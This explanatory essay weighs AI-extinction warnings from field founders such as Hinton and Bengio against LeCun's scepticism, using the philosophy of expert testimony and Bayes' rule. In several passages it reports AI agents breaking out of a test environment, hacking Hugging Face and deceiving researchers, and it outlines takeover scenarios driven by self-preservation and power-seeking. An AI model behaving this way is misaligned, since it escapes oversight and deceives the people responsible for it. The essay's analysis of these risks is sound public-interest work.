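# How seriously to take warnings of human extinction from AI when they come from the field's founders

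## The warnings and the people who gave them

Modern artificial intelligence rests on work that a small number of scientists did between the 1980s and the 2010s. Several of them, most famously Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now say the technology could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the field's highest prize with both, says it will not. Most people who hear this dispute, including legislators, cannot check the technical claims themselves, so they have to decide how much weight to give warnings from the field's founders.

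People on all sides use a few terms loosely. Extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future, such as a world where people live on but machines make every important decision. Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Most of the warnings are about superintelligence, and only indirectly about the systems people use today.

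The feared scenario begins with companies training AI systems to reach goals and making each generation better at it. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that staying in operation and gaining control over the surroundings help with almost any goal. A very capable system would therefore tend towards both, even if nobody asked for either. A system far more capable than its makers could then take control away from them, and it might get rid of people as a by-product of some innocent task, a possibility Hinton describes in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

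### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

All three worked on neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units joined by adjustable connections. People train a network to recognise a face or continue a sentence instead of writing rules for it. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusts the connections to reduce the errors. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of units, and it was unfashionable for much of the time that the three spent on it.

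Hinton, a British-born computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote the 1986 paper that brought backpropagation to wide attention, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that training can correct all of them together. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network in an image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field. LeCun, at Bell Labs in the late 1980s, developed convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns at every position in an image. Banks later used them to read cheques. Bengio, in Montreal, built a network in the early 2000s that learned to predict the next word of a text by turning words into lists of numbers. In 2014 he and two colleagues introduced attention, which lets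 a network weigh which parts of a text matter for the next step. Today's chatbots depend on both ideas.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to the Nobel Prize (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, with John Hopfield. Bengio is the most cited living scientist, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

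The worry predates this work. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them, at some stage, to take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, a result he called an "intelligence explosion". All three reasoned from first principles because they had nothing resembling such a machine to examine. Hinton and Bengio took up the question after watching systems built on their own ideas improve faster than they had expected.

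### The warnings of 2023

Hinton left Google in 2023 after more than ten years there. He said he could talk freely about the risks of AI only outside the company, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). In 2023 he also gave his first estimate of the chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity, about 10%, and he raised it a year later.

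Bengio changed direction at about the same time. In an open letter to the researchers who trained under him or on his work, Bengio (2026) describes how for years he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He calls this "motivated reasoning". He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he told himself that the catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that somebody else would fix them. He found that position too hard to keep up after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, showed him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to systems that nobody knows how to control. He has worked on the risks ever since, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design.

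On 30 May 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors of AI signed, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies of the time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let each expert see how many others shared it. Because it is so short, signing it commits a person to fairly little. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could have signed it as sincerely as someone who thought it was one in two.

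LeCun did not sign. He publicly dismissed the fear that year, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, and he has not softened since leaving to start his own company, AMI Labs. In an interview that Forlini published on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. People had new reasons to worry after July, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was running broke out of a supposedly closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun had "zero concerns" about that. He said the agents had done what their operators asked and the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He also thinks that many people in AI safety have an agenda, which he traces to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long taken an interest in AI risk.

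Hinton draws the opposite lesson from the same break-in. In the interview Ma reports, he points out that the agents worked out how to collaborate and then conspired to deceive the researchers. But the two accounts are more compatible than either man's tone suggests. Hinton fears precisely the kind of system that pursues the goal it was given by means nobody wanted. He and LeCun disagree about whether better engineering will keep containing such systems as they become more capable.

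LeCun gave more of his reasons at an event in Seoul on 12 October, which 박 (2026) covered for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction because present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that, with proper safety standards, building AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, and that progress will come gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful machine will appear overnight. His point about present AI does not really address the warning, since Hinton and Bengio are worried about its successors and could accept that point. His claim about gradual progress does address it, because if he is right, people will get many chances to notice and repair a fault before one could cause extinction.

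Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who taught for decades at Berkeley, is also a doubter. In an October interview, which appears in English in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He doesn't object to people discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks it does real harm once it becomes the main thing people say about AI.

### September 2026

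Until the autumn of 2026, the argument over AI extinction warnings was mostly among specialists. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mainly at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He also wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that many senior figures speak more mildly to the press than in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints parts of the thread. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon left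 two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, which bears on his sincerity.

A resignation post by a young researcher might have faded in a day or two, but a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, kept this one going. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

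Other employees followed. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more careful than most. He said he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he saw a number of ways for AI to go badly for humanity and thought people would be lucky to avoid them all. Outside the companies the reception was mixed, and a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a doom loop.

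The episode also made the insiders' slang "P(doom)" famous. The term means a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though the exact outcome and the period vary from speaker to speaker. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to machines that escape human control.

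Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* the day after Coxon's post. He said that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that nobody knows how to produce a sensible one, and that it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he was surer about the timing. He used to think such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. In October he gave the *Guardian* a figure of 10–20% over the coming decades. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had complained that this number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied, according to 凤凰网, that he was not predicting anything and wanted to get across that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Anyone who quotes his figure as a measurement therefore claims more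 for it than he does.

Bengio offered no figure. In his response to the resignation on 9 September, which 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* reports from CNBC, he said that scientists inside the companies often see a model's dangers months before the public can use it, and that society needs to hear from them. Two days later he published a long post about why AI agents misbehave. He explains there that when he writes of a system "trying" to do something, he means a mechanism and is making no claim about consciousness. He concludes that the misbehaviour could grow more severe as the systems grow more capable, unless developers revisit the principles on which they train them, and he calls the outcome avoidable. By October, with LawZero newly funded by Canada and Germany, he was writing that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control.

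Paul Christiano also spoke up that week, the same week he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. He is not a founder in the sense that Hinton is, but he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique by which companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he later worked on AI safety for the US Commerce Department. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If companies built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and in that case, he wrote, "most people could die".

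### The Hinton Lectures

Two months later Christiano set out his view at length as the speaker at the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto that Hinton hosts. Hinton spoke first and admitted that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him comparing the task to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult".

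Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He then defined "takeover", which few people in this debate do, as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, as helpless as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. Even if they did not, he would regard it as the end of human self-determination. By "high" he means "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. He hopes that governments will slow it down and that the true figure is lower.

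In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes some of these remarks and paraphrases others, under the subheading that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano made a somewhat weaker claim, that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. The most likely cause can still have a probability well below half, as heart disease does in many rich countries.

On 16 November he gave another figure on a podcast, stressing that he spoke as a private citizen. He put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also saw maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows. His takeover estimate is compatible with his earlier figure,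 but only just. A steady risk of 10% a year adds up to about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). To reach 50% in the same time, the yearly risk must rise after the first year, or development at full speed must be much more dangerous than the course he expects, and he appears to believe both.

### What each of them claimed

The warnings differ in at least three ways: the outcome they describe, the period they cover, and what the speaker assumes people will do in the meantime. News reports tend to summarize them all as experts saying that AI could kill everyone.

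| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Stated chance | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, May 2023 | Extinction | None | None | None |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Extinction | About ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" | None stated |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% | None stated |
| Bengio, September 2026 | Worsening misbehaviour by AI | None | None | Training methods stay the same |
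| Coxon, September 2026 | Extinction | By the end of the decade | "Could" happen | None stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | More than 10% | None stated |
| Christiano, lectures | Takeover | Three years | About 50% | Development at full speed |
| Christiano, podcast | Takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Higher if developers race |
| LeCun, October 2026 | Extinction or takeover | None | Not worried "at all" | Proper safety standards |

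Christiano's numbers are the most alarming in the table, but neither is a probability of extinction. To get one, a reader would have to multiply the chance of a takeover by the chance that a takeover kills everybody. He gave no number for the second probability, saying only that many or most people would die. If it were one in ten, his 50% figure would become a 5% chance of extinction, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate. Company heads have been imprecise too. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much besides extinction.

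The period matters because risk accumulates. A 10% risk over the next ten years implies at least 10% over the century, but someone who gives 10% for the century may think the next ten years are nearly safe. The assumptions behind an estimate also matter. A forecast that assumes AI development will continue at full speed is partly a plea to slow down, and if governments listen, the forecaster can be right about the danger even though nothing happens. An all-things-considered estimate already includes the chance that governments listen. Hubinger and Hinton seem to intend their estimates that way, though neither said so explicitly.

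Reporters lost track of these differences almost immediately. The September article in 凤凰网 attributes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% to Coxon, and 董 opens with a summary in which Hinton puts the chance above 10%, though he had only agreed that 10% was not unreasonable. Coxon's central claim, unlike these estimates, was about what his colleagues believe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has criticised the AI companies for years and thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy, accepts that claim. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that Coxon, having worked at both companies, can presumably testify to what many people there think. Whether they are right is a separate question, which Marcus believes lies partly outside Coxon's expertise.

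Someone who cannot fully check the warning can therefore ask three questions. Is the speaker competent to judge this particular danger, and not just to build neural networks? Is the speaker sincere? Does anything support the claim besides the speaker's word? A listener might well answer yes to the first two for Hinton and Bengio. But LeCun, who disagrees with them, holds the same prize for the same body of work and seems just as sincere, so the third question matters a good deal.

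## What an expert's warning adds as evidence

People often judge a claim partly by who makes it. Philosophers call this the argument from authority, and logic textbooks used to list it among the fallacies. Douglas Walton, who spent decades studying everyday arguments, defends it in *On a razor's edge* as reasonable but defeasible, meaning that it stands until somebody finds a good reason against it. Applied to Hinton, it runs like this:

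1. Hinton is an expert on whether AI could cause human extinction.
2. He sincerely believes that the risk is serious.
3. When experts hold a belief on this kind of question, they tend to be right.
4. So the claim that the risk is serious gains some support.

The conclusion is deliberately weak, since a claim can gain support and still be improbable.

Most public objections are to one of the premises. People who point out that Hinton won his prizes for work on neural networks, not extinction, dispute the first. Those who allege hype, vanity or hidden agendas dispute the second. Those who cite scientific scares that came to nothing, or point out that LeCun has the same prize and the opposite opinion, dispute the third. Huang's complaint that Hinton's 10–20% has no basis in research is a bit different, because it undermines the estimate, and Hinton could think the risk serious without having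 one.

Some of these objections need more evidence than others. In a version of the argument that Walton worked out for computer programs, a critic needs evidence to claim that the expert is untrustworthy or that other experts disagree. Experts' disagreement about AI extinction is easy to show. But anyone may ask, without evidence, what the expert's opinion is based on, and the argument fails until someone answers. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's reason for presuming sincerity, as Baril summarises it in a review of *Epistemic Authority*, is that people naturally say what they think is true and need a special reason to do otherwise.

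Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, argues against the third premise for experts in general. His best evidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, which found them only slightly more accurate than chance. Mizrahi argues that nobody would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time, so we shouldn't trust experts who do no better. But some of his other evidence is more favorable to experts than he acknowledges. He cites an estimate that one medical diagnosis in twelve is wrong enough to risk serious harm. That rate is alarming, but it also implies that eleven diagnoses in twelve are free of such serious errors.

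Expertise is evidently more reliable on some questions than on others. Doctors see many similar patients and often find out what happened to them, whereas Tetlock's forecasters were mostly guessing about one-off events. A forecast of human extinction is much closer to those guesses than to a diagnosis, which probably makes the third premise the weakest of the three here. It still has some force, because part of the warning is about the present. Hinton says nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than its makers, and a founder of the field is in a good position to know that.

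### Why rely on experts at all

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains why nobody can insist on seeing the evidence for everything instead of taking other people's word. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, but he doesn't have the evidence for either. He could look into a few such beliefs but not all of them, and some may be beyond him. He lost a "desperate" struggle with first-year calculus, and he suspects he could never follow the case for relativity however long he tried.

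His solution is that a person can have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons. A patient who can't read her own scan still has grounds to accept her cardiologist's diagnosis if she knows that the cardiologist trained for years, examined her properly and is respected by other doctors. If she believed only what she had checked herself, most of her beliefs would be crude and badly tested. And if second-hand belief were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what it knew.

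Hardwig concludes from this that laypeople may put objections to an expert but have to let the expert decide whether the objections are any good. He makes an exception for doubts about whether the expert is honest, biased or afraid of colleagues. These doubts matter less among specialists, who can test a biased colleague's argument for themselves. Because laypeople can't do this, it is reasonable for the public to take an interest in Hinton's motives.

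Hardwig also concedes that when experts disagree, a layperson may have no method for choosing between them and must either suspend judgement or pick a side on some non-rational basis. This is a large concession in the case of AI, because Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk. Hardwig shows that deference can be rational, but a layperson still has to work out whom to defer to, and how far.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

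A listener who accepts someone as an expert probably already had an opinion on the question, and philosophers disagree about what she should do with it. Zagzebski thinks the expert's view should replace it, and follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in calling this preemption. Once the listener judges that someone is more likely than she is to get the truth on a question, that person's belief replaces her own reasons for and against. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) adds that the listener keeps her old reasons and can still use them for other questions, but not to second-guess the authority on this one.

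Raz bases his argument for preemption on track records. If an expert is right more often than the listener, the listener replaces a better judge with a worse one whenever she overrules the expert, so she will do best if she never does. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which subjects guess whether a green or a red light will flash, and green flashes 75% of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

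Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that the listener could do as well as the rats without preemption if she kept all her own reasons but gave the expert's opinion so much weight that it always outweighed them. She could do better by following the expert except when she knew the expert was wrong, but to spot those cases she would need the reasons that preemption makes her set aside. Preemption also leaves a churchgoer with no good grounds to reject a trusted pastor's teaching that women are morally inferior to men, and it gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, as a jury does when it hears experts from both sides and weighs their testimony with the other evidence.

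A schoolteacher who has always thought of killer computers as a film plot hears Hinton on the radio. She could replace her own opinion with his, but he has given several. In May 2023, in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he said he didn't want to give a number, then said that somebody with very little understanding of what is going on should say 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), a page of quotations that accompanies a book about the danger, quotes him as putting the risk at more than 50% in 2024. In September 2026 he thought 10% not unreasonable and 1% silly. Yet on 21 October *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him in its headline as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us".

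Part of this spread comes from differences in what the figures represent. Hinton has said that the figure above 50% is his own impression, and that he usually gives a lower one to allow for colleagues who are less worried. The 1% may refer to a narrower outcome or a shorter period. Even so, a teacher who simply adopted his stated estimate would have had to change hers about fiftyfold in two years.

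Weighing suits the teacher better than preemption. She can conclude from all these statements that Hinton is seriously worried, without relying on any of his numbers, and she can weigh LeCun's opinion too when she hears it the next day. But preemption does get something right about her. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends it against Lackey by pointing out that expert claims can sound absurd to laypeople and still be true. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would hang 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people expect it to barely lift. The teacher's feeling that AI extinction belongs in films is similar. She would have it whether or not the danger was real, so it should count for very little against the judgment of someone who has worked on these systems for fifty years.

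### One warning in numbers

If a warning is something to weigh, Bayes' rule shows how much it weighs. The rule is easiest to use with odds, so that a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Hinton's claim is that the risk of extinction is serious, not that extinction will happen. Say "serious" means that a fully informed and impartial judge would put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives this claim a probability of 1% before she hears from any founder. She thinks a founder would issue a public warning with probability 0.7 if the risk were serious, and with probability 0.2 if it were not, perhaps by honest mistake. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, so a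 warning raises her odds from 1:99 to 3.5:99, which is a probability of 3.5 ÷ 102.5, or about 3.4%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new technologies, each with one founder, ten carry a serious risk, and seven of their founders warn about it. The other 990 carry no serious risk, but 198 of their founders warn of one anyway. Seven of the 205 warnings, or 3.4%, are right.

The warning has more than tripled the listener's belief that the risk is serious, but she should still think it probably isn't. The 3.4% is her probability that the risk is serious, not her probability of extinction. If "serious" means at least a 10% chance of extinction, her probability of extinction is at least 0.34%, plus whatever she allows for the case in which the risk is not serious.

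| Belief before | Chance of a warning if the risk is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 | 12.4% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |

The chance that founders would speak up about a real danger makes little difference. Even if they were certain to, the listener's estimate would reach only 4.8%. The rate of false alarms matters far more, and cutting it from 0.2 to 0.05 raises her estimate to 12.4%. The value of Hinton's warning as evidence therefore depends mostly on how often someone like him would warn about a technology that was in fact safe. Critics who question his competence or motives are in effect arguing that this rate is high.

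The starting belief also matters. People who begin at 1%, 10% and 50% end up at 3.4%, 28% and 78% after hearing Hinton's testimony, even though they all reason correctly. His testimony cannot settle their disagreement, because they disagreed before he spoke, and at least some of that disagreement comes from how they judge the argument behind the warning.

People seem to reason roughly this way without calculating. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) built a fuller Bayesian model that includes both the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing they found an expert-backed claim broadly matched the model.

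### Expected warnings, changes of mind and silence

A warning should hardly change anyone's view if the speaker would have given it whether or not the risk was serious, because the two probabilities are then nearly equal and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Christiano's lecture in November 2026 was partly like this. In 2023, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, he had already put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time at 46%. His "coin flip" should not have surprised anyone who remembered those figures, but his timing, within three years, was new. Repeating a warning adds even less evidence, since someone who hears Hinton's fifth interview learns mainly that he has not changed his mind.

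News coverage can also make a warning look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose three founders independently decide whether to warn, each with the probabilities in the first row of the table, and reporters quote any who do. The chance that at least one founder warns is 97% if the risk is serious and 49% if it is not. The headline "AI founder warns of extinction" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, compared with 3.5 for a warning from a founder the listener picked in advance.

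An expert's warning can count for more when it follows a change of mind. Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than anything he was building, and that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to human survival. Then he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. Bengio's reversal after ChatGPT seems to have been more painful. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he calls himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring the harmful uses of his research. According to TIME, he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would "really like to be convinced" that there is no need to worry.

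An expert with a history of optimism about AI was never very likely to warn. Suppose the probability of a warning was 0.4 if the risk is serious and 0.05 if it is not. Both numbers are lower than in the first example, but their ratio is 8, so a listener who had put the chance of serious risk at 1% would raise it to 7.5%. Habit and pride make an optimist less likely to raise a false alarm, whereas they lead a lifelong worrier to see danger where there is none.

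There are good reasons to give these changes of mind limited weight. By their own account, Hinton and Bengio misjudged the question for most of their careers, which is a reason to be less confident in their judgement of it now. Bengio was reacting to ChatGPT, which anyone could try, so a listener who has already taken it into account should not count it again because it alarmed him. And with many thousands of AI researchers, some will change their minds in each direction every year, and those who become frightened make better headlines. The same reasoning applies when an expert becomes less worried. If Hinton really has lowered his estimate from over 50% to 1%, anyone who became more worried because of him in 2023 should now become less worried.

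If a warning would raise a listener's belief that the risk is serious, its absence must lower that belief. In the first example, a founder stays silent with probability 0.3 if the risk is serious and 0.8 if it is not, a ratio of 0.375, so silence lowers the listener's belief from 1% to about 0.4%. The fall is smaller than the rise would have been because she expected silence with a probability of almost 80%. Averaged over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, her belief stays at exactly 1%. If it did not, she could predict which way the evidence would move her on average, and she should already have changed her belief.

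But she can learn something from an expert's silence only if the expert has thought about the question and feels free to answer it. Before 2023 Hinton had not given it much thought, and he told Lazarus that some self-censorship is inevitable for anyone who works for an organisation. The same could be true of many researchers who have never commented on extinction, so it would be a mistake to count them all as sceptics.

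### Authority in science

Working scientists take people's word for things all the time, though a scientist might object that only evidence counts in science, never authority. The Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, means roughly "take nobody's word for it". Hardwig cites a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s whose 99 authors had searched more than two million photographs and found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Scientists generally repeat a colleague's experiment only if it is important and something about it seems fishy.

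The objection is partly right, though. Testimony stands in for evidence that the listener has not seen or could not follow. Once a mathematician has checked a proof line by line, she gains very little from hearing that a famous colleague believes it. Hardwig denies that an expert's word is evidence for the claim at all. He argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when one more person hears that an expert accepts it, and that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the actual evidence. That is true of the case as a whole, but the listener still knows more than she did before, which is all she needs to update by Bayes' rule.

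It is less clear what evidence lies behind a warning of extinction. The physicists had photographs, while Hinton has a feel for neural networks that he built up over half a century and an argument about goals and power that he can explain to a radio audience in a few minutes. He described the whole subject to Lazarus as "unknown territory". His testimony therefore relies less than a physicist's on evidence people cannot see, and they can examine more of his case directly.

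Even a small rise in probability can be enough to justify an investigation. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for doctors in England, decided in 2015 that family doctors should generally send adults for urgent cancer tests when their symptoms suggest about a 3% chance of the disease. Nearly all of those patients turn out not to have cancer, but hardly anyone thinks their doctors were wrong to refer them. A government that raised its estimate from 1% to 3.4% after hearing Hinton would be in much the same position. It couldn't justify announcing that AI is going to kill everyone, but it could easily justify paying for research into how serious the risk is. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, worries that deference to experts, however reasonable, tends to shut down debate. That is a real danger when officials treat a warning as settling the question,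 but much less of one when they treat it as a reason to investigate. Restricting the technology would cost far more than studying it, so it needs a stronger case than one founder's warning.

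## Whether building AI makes someone an expert on its dangers

Hinton is an expert on neural networks. Whether that makes him an expert on human extinction depends on what predicting it requires. A forecaster would need to know how today's AI systems work and how fast they will improve. They would need some idea of how a system far more capable than people would behave, and how companies, governments and armies would respond. They would also need to know what it takes to kill every human being, including those on remote islands.

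The founders know a great deal about how the systems work, though less than people tend to assume. They devised the procedures by which a network learns but did not choose what it learns. Robert Wright explains, in a book excerpt that Fortune (2026) published, that a language model starts training with nothing like a dictionary and finishes with its own way of representing what words mean, which researchers took a while to understand. Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge but "it wasn't put in by people". Nobody can yet say what every connection in a large network is for, as the designer of a jet engine can for every part.

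The founders have informed opinions about the pace of AI improvement and a mixed record of predicting it. Nobody has observed a superintelligence. Founders have an advantage in reasoning about how one would behave, because they know how training works and how weaker systems misbehave, but some safety researchers have studied the question for much longer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little contact with the main ideas of that research. Bengio has worked on AI safety since 2023 and is now a specialist. But political scientists and military planners know more than the founders about how states respond to threats, and epidemiologists know more about how disease spreads.

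The founders have more expertise on some of their claims than on others. Hinton is drawing mostly on his own field when he says that nobody knows how to control a system much cleverer than its makers. His estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction also depends on subjects outside that field, including war and disease.

### Doing the work and talking about it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory from interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while those with interactional expertise can't, but have spent so long among people who do that they can discuss it as equals. Collins spent years with physicists who hunt for gravitational waves. He and a gravitational-wave physicist then answered the same questions about the subject, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist.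 Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins.

Interactional expertise helps anyone who wants to judge a question that crosses several fields, because nobody has time to become both a working virologist and a general. But it takes long immersion, and a prize in a different subject doesn't supply it. According to 董, Hinton told the BBC in September that AI could design very nasty viruses and would have many ways to wipe people out if it wanted to. He may well be right, but he was speaking as a well-read layman, and the same claim about viruses from a virologist would be stronger evidence.

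### Trespassing on a question nobody owns

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) calls experts who pass judgement outside their field trespassers. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran studies and found that the doses didn't work. Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science, while vitamin manufacturers funded his campaign and grew rich.

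Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction that ended the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers to answer. The question of whether AI could cause human extinction is at least as hybridized, and researchers also have no past case to study.

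An expert who makes claims outside his own field can defend himself in a few ways. He can say that the other fields have nothing relevant to offer, which is hard to maintain about epidemiology when the subject is human extinction. He can say that his own field's evidence settles the matter, but then he has to explain why equally qualified colleagues disagree. Or he can say that his skills carry over. Ballantyne takes this last defence most seriously and examines the psychological research on it.

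In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Some of them had first heard an explanation of how light bends at the surface. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Their knowledge carried over because the new task involved the same physics. In a later study, historians and high-school students used contradictory documents to try to work out what had happened at the Battle of Lexington. Historians of other countries did worse than specialists in American history but better than the students. Skills can carry over to a new task, but they help less the more it differs from the old one, and psychologists have found little evidence that they carry over to very different tasks.

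By this standard, a founder's judgement about today's networks should apply fairly well to somewhat more capable networks trained in similar ways, less well to a superintelligence that works on different principles, and hardly at all to whether an army could stop one.

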